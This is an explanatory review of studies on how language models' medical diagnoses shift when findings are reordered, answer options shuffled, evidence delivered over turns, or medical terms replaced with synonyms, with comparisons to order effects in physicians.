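Most chatbots have a second source of order effects, because each token's representation can depend only on that token and those to its left. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* that the model therefore represents a case description identically whatever instructions follow it. Within the description, if the text lists "chest pain, sweating", the vector for "sweating" can depend on the chest pain, but not vice versa. Swapping the two findings reverses this dependence. An encoder such as ClinicalBERT uses the words on both sides, so it lacks this asymmetry. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect* also cites work by Xiao and colleagues in which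 language models gave disproportionate attention to the first tokens of a text, however uninformative those tokens were.

In long records, accuracy may also depend on where a fact appears. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested how well six model variants retrieved facts from patient records. Accuracy was 59.5% when the answer lay between 20% and 30% of the way through the record, and 37.6% when it lay between 70% and 80%. The confidence intervals are wide, at 46–71% and 23–53%. The questions also seem to have differed between positions, so some of the gap may come from facts that were harder to find. Position matters much more in a hospital record of many pages than in a paragraph with five symptoms.

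Finally, models learn from notes with a standard layout. *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026) describes medical reports that begin with what the doctor saw and end with the diagnosis. Because this order is fixed, a model in training can predict the later text from the earlier text alone and rely too heavily on it. The paper's method shuffles the segments during training to prevent this. Similarly, a model that has mostly seen laboratory results after the history might use them less well when they come first. The paper works with images and does not test this.

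### Swapped halves in notes on appendicitis

These causes explain why an order effect is possible, but experiments are needed to measure its size. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, June 2026) reports an experiment that included some of that year's leading models. It used records of children with suspected appendicitis from two German hospitals, 202 from Regensburg and 301 from Düsseldorf.

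The records were tables, so the researchers first converted them to notes. A template turned each table into first-person sentences, such as "My temperature was …", and Llama-3.1-8B rewrote these as more natural prose. For the reordered version, they swapped the two halves of the template text and had Llama rewrite the swapped text. Six language models then gave a yes-or-no diagnosis of appendicitis for each note.

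The researchers compared these models with ClaMPAPP, a hybrid system of their own. It uses Llama-3.1-8B only to extract features from the note, such as the white cell count and the diameter of the appendix. A program discards implausible values, and XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning model trained on the tables of 580 other Regensburg patients, makes the prediction. These are the results before and after the swap, where a missed case is a child with appendicitis whom the system judged not to have it:

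| System | Regensburg: accuracy | Regensburg: missed cases | Düsseldorf: accuracy | Düsseldorf: missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaMPAPP (hybrid) | 85.1% → 80.7% | 2 → 0 | 80.7% → 76.4% | 15 → 17 |
| o3-pro | 75.2% → 51.5% | 7 → 19 | 72.4% → 79.4% | 67 → 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% → 62.4% | 17 → 19 | 70.8% → 79.7% | 78 → 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3% → 58.4% | 36 → 31 | 70.4% → 76.1% | 76 → 44 |
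| MedGemma-4B | 73.8% → 51.5% | 40 → 75 | 64.8% → 70.1% | 89 → 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3% → 47.5% | 21 → 41 | 70.8% → 72.1% | 57 → 44 |
| OASST-Pythia-12B | 43.6% → 44.6% | 1 → 4 | 73.1% → 74.1% | 18 → 28 |

In the Regensburg results, GPT-5.5 kept the highest accuracy of the six language models after the swap, but it lost 12.4 points. The loss came mainly from false alarms, which rose from 34 to 57, while missed cases rose from 17 to 19. Llama-3.1-8B lost 18.8 points and ended up below the 57.4% that a program would score by answering "no appendicitis" for every child. The hybrid lost 4.4 points, which the paper reports as 5.2% because it measures the loss relative to the starting accuracy. The hybrid missed no cases after the swap, but its false alarms rose from 28 to 39.

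In Düsseldorf, every language model became more accurate after the swap, and only the hybrid became less accurate. Bateni and Abdolali describe the Düsseldorf result as "less severe degradation", but their figures show an improvement. The mix of patients partly explains this, because diagnosing appendicitis more often helps accuracy where most of the children have it. About 76% of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, against 43% in Regensburg. After the swap, GPT-5.5 diagnosed appendicitis in 209 children instead of 162 in Düsseldorf, and in 124 instead of 103 in Regensburg. o3-pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also diagnosed it more often in both hospitals.

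The paper gives only totals, from which we can calculate the minimum number of changed verdicts, though the true numbers could be much higher. GPT-5.5 must have changed its verdict on at least 25 of the 202 children in Regensburg (12%) and at least 47 of the 301 in Düsseldorf (16%). By this measure it was less stable in Düsseldorf, where its accuracy rose. The minimum for the hybrid is 13 children in each hospital.

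It is less clear how much of this comes from order. Swapping the findings was fairly safe, since the template mostly lists measurements and signs. Even "migratory pain", which starts near the navel and moves to the lower right, is a single finding, so the swap leaves its sequence intact. The problem is that rewriting the notes introduced errors. When the researchers checked 31 rewritten Regensburg notes against the tables, 17 contained at least one error among about 20 features, mostly omissions and contradictions. If the reordered notes had errors equally often and independently, about 80% of the pairs would contain an error in at least one note. The paper's sample note gives a white cell count of 7.7 per microlitre, when the true figure must be about 7,700.

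So each pair of notes differs in order, wording and sometimes facts. The hybrid lost little accuracy on the same notes, which suggests that most of the important facts remained, although XGBoost's tolerance of missing values may also explain the result. A second rewrite in the original order would have shown how much the verdicts change without a swap, but Bateni and Abdolali report no such control and no repeat runs. All nine figures for the hybrid on the original Düsseldorf notes are identical to those for LightGBM, another classifier, which worked directly from the tables. This may be a copying error, so the hybrid's baseline needs checking.

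### Tests before and since

An older experiment avoided the rewriting problem by moving whole sections of real records. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used the MIMIC records of 2,400 patients with appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). They kept the history of the illness first and arranged the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging after it in all six possible orders. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences in results between orders.

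Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis differed by 18.0 percentage points between the best and worst orders. The largest gaps for OASST and WizardLM were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis. Each figure is the model's widest gap across four diseases and six orders, so a typical swap would have changed accuracy less. The best order for each model also differed by disease, so no single order would have solved the problem.

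These figures are out of date. All three models were versions of Llama 2 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The longest case had 15,023 tokens, so the models had to summarise the imaging reports of long cases before diagnosing them. Hager and colleagues could not include GPT-4 because the rules for MIMIC data prohibited sending records to outside companies. Their experiment shows that order mattered a great deal for some older models, and its design is still worth copying.

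There is little evidence on models from 2026 beyond the appendicitis experiment and a study by Srirag and colleagues. They gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and four open models 425 simulated conversations between a triage nurse and a patient, and asked the models to judge urgency rather than name a disease. When the researchers moved the first four utterances, which contain the chief complaint, to the end, all six models' agreement with the correct urgency levels returned to baseline once they had the whole conversation. However, shuffling the conversation in pairs of turns changed every model's agreement, even when the models had the whole conversation.

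Srirag and colleagues conclude from the shuffling results that whatever comes first determines the decision. This fits poorly with the delayed chief complaint results, where agreement recovered even though other utterances came first. Perhaps shuffling lowers agreement by making the conversation less coherent. Agreement, like accuracy, can also stay the same while individual decisions change.

Neither of these experiments moves individual findings within a text and compares the resulting diagnosis rankings. As of early October, no one appears to have published such a test on a leading 2026 model, or any reordering test on the successors to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

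### Shuffling the answer options

When a test offers the candidate diagnoses as lettered options, the tester can shuffle those too. This leaves the patient description unchanged and checks whether the model favours certain letters or positions in the answer list. Many papers on "order sensitivity" in medicine report this kind of test, which does not directly measure sensitivity to the order of findings.

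The results also vary widely. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, found shifts of less than 1 percentage point for the two models they tested. DeepSeek V3 scored 66.70% with the answer options in their original order and 67.02% after shuffling, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.11% and 47.75%. These are averages over six sets of questions, and on single sets accuracy rose or fell by up to about 3 points. Some of that change was variation between runs.

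*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) also counted changed answers, and found that MedGemma had a flip rate of 59.1% on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 32.0% on 200 MedQA questions, and by 27 and 45 points on two other sets. It interprets this as a sign that the model relies heavily on the position of the options. However, a fall to nearly the 25% expected from guessing could also be a scoring error, because the results would look much the same if the software had failed to move the answer key along with the options.

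Shuffling the answer options can even raise accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested 60 triage cases with four options, from staying at home to going to the emergency department, under all 23 other assignments of letters to options. Averaged over these, the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B lost 2.8 and 2.2 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B tended to choose the same recommendation wherever it appeared, rather than a fixed letter, and the original lettering happened to lower its accuracy.

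Liao and colleagues permute the candidate diagnoses in a separate test, with the findings unchanged. If a tester shuffled both at once and the answer changed, the tester couldn't tell which shuffle had caused the change.

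## Reordering evidence that arrives over several turns

A chatbot that questions a patient receives the findings one at a time and can name a diagnosis before it has them all. This changes what a reordering test measures. Suppose the example patient's five findings arrive in two different orders:

| Turn | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crushing chest pain | breathlessness |
| 2 | sweating | no fever |
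| 3 | nausea | nausea |
| 4 | breathlessness | sweating |
| 5 | no fever | crushing chest pain |

A model that answers after turn 2 will probably name a heart attack in order A. In order B, the first two turns contain only breathlessness and the absence of fever, so pulmonary embolism would be a reasonable guess. A model that ignored order could give both answers, because the facts available after turn 2 differ. The condition f(T(x)) = f(x) applies only when both inputs contain the same facts, which here happens only after turn 5.

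A changed answer at turn k is a failure of invariance only if the same set of findings has arrived by that turn in both orders. The two sets always match at the last turn but rarely before it. Two random orders of five findings have a one in ten chance of starting with the same two findings, in either order. With 26 findings, the chance that the first ten match as a set is about one in 5.3 million.

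Answering after two findings may still be a dangerous mistake, but it is a mistake about when to stop gathering evidence. To isolate the effect of order, a tester has to either prevent the model from answering until both runs have received the same findings or compare only the pairs of runs in which it waited that long.

### Two figures from one experiment

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report results for both kinds of comparison in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each, with ten candidate diagnoses per case. After each finding, the model either waits or chooses a diagnosis, and its first choice is final. If it never chooses, the case counts as unanswered.

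For each case, three language models independently marked the first turn at which the findings were enough to identify the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. This sufficiency point was turn 21 on average. The researchers then reordered the findings before it in up to four ways and left the rest in place. Any two runs of the same case that reach the sufficiency point have therefore received the same findings.

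Reordering the evidence changed the final outcome in 29.0–52.9% of all pairs of runs, depending on the model, including pairs in which only one run ended in a diagnosis. When both runs reached the sufficiency point, reordering changed the outcome in 6.2–20.6% of pairs for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Qwen3-8B, answered too early in 99.1% of cases, which left only seven cases to compare.

The higher range includes all the runs that ended early, by which point the two orders had usually supplied different findings. It describes what a user would experience if the software acted on the model's first answer. The lower range comes closer to a test of invariance, but it covers only the cases in which the model did not answer early, which number 76 for Qwen3-14B and 832 for Kimi-K2.5. Because the two ranges cover different sets of cases, subtracting one figure from the other would not give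 the effect of early answering.

Even the lower range measures more than the effect of order, because after the sufficiency point one run may answer at once while the other waits for more findings or never answers. The three models with the highest figures (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of Kimi) also left about a third of cases unanswered. This may explain why the outcomes differed although the models' probabilities for the ten diagnoses were close. At the sufficiency point, the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two orders was 0.009 to 0.044 for these eight models, on a scale that runs to 0.69 with natural logarithms. In many pairs, both runs may have given the same disease the highest probability and differed only in whether the model gave it as an answer. Feng and colleagues do not report the two kinds of change separately, so this is a guess.

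They also report no repeat-run baseline, but other edits give a rough idea of how easily the outcomes change. Assigning new letters to the same ten diagnoses, with the findings in their original order, changed 9.7–28.8% of outcomes. For five models, the researchers also measured the effect of adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the weather:

| Model | Irrelevant text added | Findings reordered | Findings reordered, with EVD-Harness |
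|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.5% | 37.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.0% | 33.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 18.7% | 32.1% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.6% | 44.5% | 2.9% |

Reordering changed Qwen3.8-27B's outcomes more often than irrelevant text did, by 29 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was only 6 points, so the 33.0% of its outcomes that changed under reordering are weak evidence of sensitivity to order in particular.

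### What the added procedure improved

The last column shows the results with EVD-Harness, a procedure that Feng and colleagues wrapped around the model. It first retrieves notes, compiled from other case reports, on how to tell the candidate diseases apart. The model then proposes a diagnosis, and a second call to the same model checks whether the findings support it over the other candidates. This call must quote the findings word for word, and software verifies the quotations. If any step fails, the procedure waits for the next finding.

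With the procedure, reordering changed 0.9–4.5% of outcomes, down from 28.5–44.5%. Accuracy rose for all five models, by 12.0 to 51.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most; it left 59.8% of cases unanswered without the procedure and 8.4% with it. Much of this gain did not depend on the notes or the check. On a sample of 200 cases, Claude's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 75.0% when the researchers showed it only its last two actions and handled its responses in the procedure's format. They did not measure which component made outcomes more stable under reordering.

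A stable outcome can also be wrong. With the procedure, Qwen3-32B changed only 4.5% of its outcomes after reordering, but it gave a wrong diagnosis in about 31% of the original cases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the starting figures do not match those of the first experiment. Kimi-K2.6 answered before the sufficiency point in 17.0% of cases in the first experiment, but in 49.6% in the comparison with EVD-Harness. Feng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

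Reasoning before each action made the models answer early far more often. With reasoning on, seven models answered before the sufficiency point in 94.1–99.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. The instruction to answer as soon as the evidence ruled out every other candidate may have contributed. Only 3 to 51 cases per model reached the sufficiency point, so a reordering test in this mode would almost always compare answers based on different evidence.

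Blocking early answers would be a simple way around this. In another experiment, without reasoning, Feng and colleagues blocked every answer before the sufficiency point, which raised accuracy in the affected cases by 29.6–48.4 points. They used the block only with the original order, but it would also delay the answer in every reordered run until the facts matched.

### A score that rewards early clues

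Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, reports that reversing the order of a fixed set of facts lowered DeepSeek V3.2's diagnostic score by 26 points (95% confidence interval 20.2 to 32.0). The test used 100 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record. The model saw all the facts of a case, but not the correct diagnosis, and ranked the six most useful ones. In fresh calls, it then diagnosed the case from the patient's initial complaint plus the first fact, the first two facts and so on up to six. The score was 70.3% with the most useful fact first and 44.3% with the order reversed.

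This score is an average over the six steps:

score = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ + a₆) / 6,

where a_k is the accuracy with k facts. Number the facts 1 to 6 by usefulness. With three facts, one order has supplied facts 1, 2 and 3 and the reversed order has supplied 6, 5 and 4, so they have nothing in common. Only a₆ compares the same facts in different orders.

A model that ignores order and gets the diagnosis right as soon as it has fact 1 would score 100% with the useful facts first and 17% in reverse, because fact 1 would then arrive only at the last of six steps. In a similar case from Ling, a woman has a longstanding nodule on her shin, and the most useful fact is that it dimples when pressed, a sign of dermatofibroma (a harmless skin growth). The model was right at all six steps with the useful facts first, but only from the fourth step onwards in reverse. This halved its score, although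 the final diagnosis was correct both times.

The formula also limits how much of the 26 points could be due to order alone. Since a₆ makes up one sixth of the score, it can account for at most 16.7 points, and only if the model got every case right in one order and wrong in the other. A more plausible gap of 10 points in a₆ would contribute 1.7. Most of the difference therefore probably reflects the value of learning the important facts early, which matters for a program that must decide what to ask next but is distinct from robustness.

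Unlike Feng and colleagues, Ling provides some evidence on noise. In a preliminary comparison of ten models on complete cases, repeating the diagnosis changed 9.1% of results from right to wrong or the reverse, even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). A small gap in a₆ would be hard to distinguish from variation of this size.

### Anchoring on the chief complaint

Srirag and colleagues looked for anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information received, in their triage conversations. Six models judged urgency on a five-level scale after the first four utterances and at four later points. The researchers measured agreement with the correct levels using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises large errors more than small ones.

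The models scored 0.59–0.70 on complete written records. They scored lower on the conversations, and their scores barely improved as they received more of a conversation. Deleting the opening utterances with the chief complaint changed the score by 0.02–0.21 at the first scoring point, and a difference remained at every later point. Deleting utterances from the first half of the remaining conversation had almost no effect on the score.

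Srirag and colleagues then allowed the models to commit to an answer at any point in a conversation, and asked three emergency clinicians to do the same on 50 of the conversations. Most models committed a quarter of the way or halfway through the utterances after the chief complaint. The clinicians tended to wait longer, and scored 0.887–0.943, compared with 0.295 for the best model.

This is strong evidence that the models made poor use of the later conversation. In four open models, the probability of the correct urgency level even fell as the conversation went on, typically by a factor of two to six. The result is weaker evidence of anchoring, because deleting the chief complaint removes facts as well as changing what comes first, and the complaint carries much of the information on this scale. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end instead, the final scores recovered, as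 the previous section described. The models seem to depend more on the complaint's content than on its position.

Earlier judgements also can't have influenced later ones, at least when the models had to answer at every point, because each point was a separate call containing only the conversation so far. Another possible cause is a bias toward the middle of the scale, since the models put most patients at levels 2 and 3 whatever their true urgency.

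### Early questions and early laboratory results

The timing of the diagnostic question can matter as much as the order of the findings. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 1,035 cases into fragments and gave them to 11 models in a fixed sequence. In one version, the model saw the question and answer options first, and could answer at any turn and revise later. In the other, the question came only with the last fragment.

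The models gave more than 55% of their answers within the first two turns, although they were told to wait for sufficient information. On the MedQA cases, GPT-5-mini was right 76.5% of the time with its first answer and 94.8% with its last. It scored 95.0% when the question came last and 95.5% when it received the whole case at once. The largest gain from asking the question last was 62.6 points, for the older medical model Med42-v2-70B on 99 skin cases.

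Fang and colleagues also varied when the laboratory results appeared. Early results made the models answer sooner, even when explicitly told to wait, and led to more errors, especially in diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests. Saving such conspicuous evidence for later turns prevented accuracy losses of up to 23.3%. The researchers attribute the loss to premature answers, so it does not show that the models would rank the diagnoses differently once they had all the facts.

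Important facts work best early in Ling's experiment and late in this one because Ling's model had to diagnose at every step and could not end the case, so an early clue could only help its score. A model that may stop can treat the same clue as enough and miss the later finding that would have corrected its diagnosis. Results also depend on whether the model may revise its answers. Under the rules of Feng and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's first answers would have been final, and its accuracy on MedQA would have been about 18 points lower.

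### Order effects in physicians

Doctors are sensitive to order as well. Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, gave doctors the same clinical information in different orders and found that later information had more influence on their conclusions. Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, measured the effect in 315 family doctors, who estimated the probability that a woman had a urinary tract infection. One group received the history and physical examination first and the laboratory results second, and the other group received them the other way round. These were the average estimates:

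| Group | At the start | After the first batch | After both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination first | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory results first | 68% | 44% | 59% |

The history and examination pointed towards an infection and the laboratory results pointed away from one. Each group ended closer to whatever it had read last, and the final estimates were 8 points apart. Probability theory does not allow this. The odds after both batches are the starting odds multiplied by the strength of each batch, and

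L(history) × L(laboratory, given history) = L(laboratory) × L(history, given laboratory),

where L is the factor by which a batch changes the odds. Both groups should therefore have finished at the same figure.

Information that comes first can also steer doctors. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined the records of about 108,000 patients with heart failure who came to US veterans' emergency departments short of breath. If the reason for the visit, recorded before the doctor saw the patient, mentioned heart failure, doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for pulmonary embolism, compared with an average testing rate of about 13%. The two groups turned out to have embolisms at similar rates, so lower risk does not readily explain the difference. But the study was observational, and the patients may have differed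 in other ways.

Given these results, it is unreasonable to expect a model to be perfectly stable before anyone compares it with a doctor, but they don't show how stable it should be. The 8-point gap is a difference between the averages of two groups, and each doctor saw only one order, so there is no flip rate to compare with the 6.2–20.6% found by Feng and colleagues. How many leading diagnoses such a shift would change depends on how far each was ahead of the next most likely one. The triage study doesn't provide a flip rate for clinicians either, because they judged the conversations only in their original order.

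Human performance matters when deciding whether a hospital would be better off with the model. To judge whether the model has a fault, the standard is that the same facts should lead to the same conclusion, apart from the variation seen in repeat runs. The family doctors also failed to meet this standard. To compare doctors and the model directly, researchers could randomly assign doctors to see the same cases in different orders, give the model both orders without letting it answer early, and measure how much the average probability of each diagnosis shifts for the doctors and for the model.

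## Replacing medical terms with synonyms

Testers need a program to replace terms such as "breathlessness" with synonyms such as "dyspnea" in thousands of patient descriptions, and the program can change the facts at almost every step. In the example patient's description, it first finds the medical terms "chest pain", "sweating", "nausea", "breathlessness" and "fever". It then links each term to a concept, the entry in a medical terminology that groups the names of one clinical idea. A mistake here affects every later step. If the program takes the "crushing" in "crushing chest pain" for a crush injury, for example, it will collect synonyms for the wrong problem.

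Next, the program collects the concept's other names. For "breathlessness" these might include "dyspnea", "shortness of breath", "SOB", an index entry such as "breath, shortness of" and terms in other languages. Many of these would not fit an English sentence, so the program needs a filter. *ColdDDI* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting drug interactions, keeps readable English drug names of 4 to 60 characters and drops any that begin with a digit or a single letter. It also drops names that look too much like the original. The number of letter pairs that the two names share, divided by the number of distinct pairs across both, must be below 0.6. "Paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" share 5 of 17 pairs (0.29) and pass. "Dyspnea" and the British spelling "dyspnoea" share 5 of 8 (0.63) and fail. The rule makes sense for testing whether a model knows a drug by another name,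 but a hospital that receives notes in both spellings would want to keep spelling variants.

If several names remain, the program needs a rule for choosing among them. Using the most similar name gives the mildest test, while searching for the name that harms the classifier's performance most makes the test an adversarial attack. Liang and colleagues use up to three names, taken in alphabetical order, which is arbitrary but easy to reproduce.

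The last step is to repair the grammar, since direct substitution can turn "he is breathless" into "he is dyspnea". Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), who rewrote captions of medical images for patients in *MEDLAYXPLAIN*, note that it would also turn "an infiltrative" into "an spreading". They therefore gave the suggested names to a language model and had it rewrite the sentence. As with reordering, testers who do this should put the original wording through the same repair. Jang and colleagues also told their model to keep the technical term in brackets at first mention, as in "swelling (edema)". This helps patients but would invalidate a robustness test, because the diagnosing model could rely on the old name and ignore the new one.

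A program that replaces several terms at once should also produce versions that each replace only one term, to show whether a single replacement changed the ranking.

### Where the synonyms come from

The largest source of synonyms is the UMLS. Its 2025AB release holds 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names from 190 vocabularies, according to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues. That is about five names per concept, but spread over 29 languages.

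The names are only useful if the program finds the right concept. Zeng and colleagues checked by hand how two common linking tools, MetaMap and scispaCy, handled the 40 answer options of ten MedQA questions. Of MetaMap's 180 links, 36% were correct, 39% were wrong and the rest were too general to be informative. Of scispaCy's 122 links, 47% were correct and 34% were wrong. Both tools return several links per phrase. MetaMap's links included at least one correct concept for every option, but the software would have had to pick it out. Linking may work better in a full case description, because short answer options give the tools little context.

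The UMLS also changes with each release. With the same scispaCy model, switching from the 2020AA release to any of three later ones changed the linked concepts in at least 99.4% of the MedQA questions. Yet 84% of the papers in the survey did not name their release. The edits are hard to reproduce if the tester doesn't name the release.

Even when a term is linked to the correct concept, a synonym listed for that concept can have a different meaning. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a vocabulary of signs and abnormalities, lists "deafness" as a synonym for "hearing impairment". In a note about a patient who struggles to follow conversations, that swap would make the hearing loss sound much more severe.

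Consumer health vocabularies collect the words that patients use. The usual problem with these words is that they are vague. For example, an "infiltrative" tumour grows into the surrounding tissue, but a patient might think a "spreading" tumour has reached other organs.

Another method uses vectors or word statistics learned from text to find words that occur in similar contexts, and treats them as synonyms. Moradi and colleagues built their synonym list this way. In one of their examples, "therapy" replaces "procedure" in a sentence about what a patient could tolerate. The words are related but not interchangeable, since a biopsy, for example, is a procedure but not a therapy. The method can also produce opposites, such as "hypertension" and "hypotension", because they fit into many of the same sentences.

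BioSyn, a tool for matching medical terms to dictionary entries, ranks candidate names by their similarity to the original term. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* combines BioSyn with word vectors to choose replacements. One of the paper's examples correctly replaces "fever" with "pyrexia", but another replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the heart or lungs, with "stethoscope", the instrument. A program that always takes the nearest candidate will make a replacement even when no true synonym exists.

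A language model can also rewrite the whole text. This method produces the best grammar but is the hardest to control, because the model may alter findings it was not asked to change. Bateni and Abdolali found such changes in more than half of the appendicitis notes they checked. Jang and colleagues cite a much lower figure from earlier work, with factual errors in up to 7% of simplified clinical reports. The safest approach is probably to take the synonym from a vocabulary, have a language model repair only the grammar around it, and then check the finished text.

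### Four kinds of swap

Papers often use "synonym" for swaps that test quite different things:

| Swap | Example | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical term for technical term | "cardiac infarction" for "myocardial infarction" | How familiar the name is |
| Lay term for clinical term | "sweating" for "diaphoresis" | Precision, and who seems to be writing |
| Abbreviation for full term | "CP" for "chest pain" | The number of possible meanings |
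| Brand name for generic drug name | "Revatio" for "sildenafil" | The reason for the treatment |

Technical pairs are usually the cleanest. Lay and clinical terms rarely match exactly, and some clinicians use "diaphoresis" only for heavy sweating.

Replacing "chest pain" with "CP" makes the text more ambiguous, because "CP" can also mean cerebral palsy. Expanding "CP" removes the ambiguity, but the program must first work out which meaning the writer intended.

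Replacing a generic drug name with a brand name can add information. Sildenafil is sold as Viagra for erectile dysfunction and as Revatio for pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. A patient who takes "sildenafil" could have either condition, but a patient who takes "Revatio" almost certainly has pulmonary hypertension. If the model ranks pulmonary hypertension higher after this substitution, the change is correct.

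### Why a different name can change the scores

A language model learns what "dyspnea" and "breathlessness" mean from the sentences in which each word appears, not from a list of synonyms. If one of the words is rare in the training text, the model has fewer examples to learn which diseases it is associated with.

*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained on one name for a concept may not recognize another. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 to give the code number of each concept in the Human Phenotype Ontology. They trained one version only on the standard names and the other also on half of the synonyms. On synonyms left out of both versions' fine-tuning, the first gave the right code 11.2% of the time and the second 92.7%. On 500 lay terms written by ChatGPT, accuracy was only 4.6% and 23.1%.

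Part of the jump to 92.7% may come from near-duplicates. For instance, the ontology lists both "hypacusis" and "hypoacusis" for hearing impairment, so a model that has learned one can easily get the other right. Llama 2 is also an old model, and recalling a code number is harder than recognising a symptom. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who fine-tunes a classifier on records from a hospital that always uses the same term for a symptom.

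The software also splits text into tokens before the model processes it. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one is split into several. "Dyspnea", for example, might become "dys", "pne" and "a". The model must then build the word's meaning from pieces that also occur in "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing) and "apnea". The extra tokens also shift all the text after them to later positions, so a synonym swap can introduce some of the position effects that reordering tests measure.

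Most evidence that the way a model splits words into tokens matters comes from tests with misspellings. Moradi and colleagues found that ClinicalELMo, which builds words from individual characters, was more robust to spelling errors than the other models they tested. *Stress Test Evaluation of Biomedical Word Embeddings* (2021) also attributes ELMo's tolerance of swapped letters to its use of characters. Neither result shows how much of the effect of substituting a synonym is due to tokenization.

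Finally, a medical term and its everyday synonym occur in different contexts. Doctors write "dyspnea" next to test results and diagnoses, while "breathless" appears in patients' messages but also in novels and sports reports. If a model ranks heart attack higher for "diaphoresis" than for "sweating", it may have learned a real pattern, because people whose symptoms appear in hospital notes are sicker on average than people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot. The model would still fail the invariance test. A tester can check for this cause by stating in both versions who wrote the description. If the rankings then move closer together, the model was probably using the vocabulary to infer who wrote the description.

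*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, found in an exploratory count that the models' use of brand names varied with who was asking. Among answers that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, 16.5% used the brand name Zoloft when a clinician was asking, and 35.3% did when people were asking for themselves. For the antipsychotic aripiprazole (Abilify), the figures were 13.4% and 36.7%. These figures describe the models' output, so they only suggest that a brand name in the input would make a model treat the text as written by a patient.

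### Clinical encoders in 2021

Moradi and colleagues tested how synonym substitution and changes in word order affected three models pretrained on hospital notes: ClinicalBERT, ClinicalXLNet and ClinicalELMo. The models marked the patients, treatments and outcomes in abstracts of clinical trials, identified how a medical problem and a treatment were related, judged whether one sentence followed from another, and rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. None of these four tasks was diagnosis.

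With at most one edit per text, the nine types of word-level edit lowered scores by an average of 5.1 to 9.1 points, depending on the model and task. With up to four edits, the loss was 10.6 to 15.3 points. ClinicalXLNet was most robust to changed word order, perhaps because it was pretrained to predict words in many different orders. ClinicalBERT was most robust to synonyms, which Moradi and colleagues attribute to its larger body of training text.

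These averages also cover deleted words and negated sentences, so they do not measure the effect of synonyms or word order alone. Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting words or negating sentences can change a text's meaning or make it nonsensical. They therefore used only 200 hand-checked samples per dataset for each of these edits.

The study compared the scores on these 200 samples with the scores on the whole test set, which had 1,422 pairs for the sentence inference task. If the 200 samples happened to be harder than the rest, accuracy would have been lower even without the edits. An accuracy of about 80% on 200 samples has a margin of error of 5.5 points, and the average loss on this task was only 6.2 to 6.9 points.

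Ten people with medical training also judged 20 samples of the riskier edits (deletion, negation, word order and synonyms). By majority vote, 30% of the samples kept their meaning, 25% changed meaning and 40% were no longer understandable. The vote was tied on the remaining 5%. The study doesn't report synonyms separately, but a tester who used such a synonym list without checking it could mistake many bad edits for model failures.

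The results for abbreviations are easier to interpret because Moradi and colleagues used every edited sample. ClinicalBERT's accuracy on the inference task fell from 82.4% to 75.2% when they abbreviated phrases, and to 77.6% when they expanded abbreviations. Abbreviating lowered scores more than expanding did for all three models on all four tasks. This is consistent with abbreviations adding ambiguity, although the two edits may not have changed the same texts.

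### Drug names

In 2024, Gallifant and colleagues swapped brand and generic drug names in existing sets of medical questions. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Language Models Are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) reports that language models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese medicines when identifying their ingredients. Both studies tested models that are now old.

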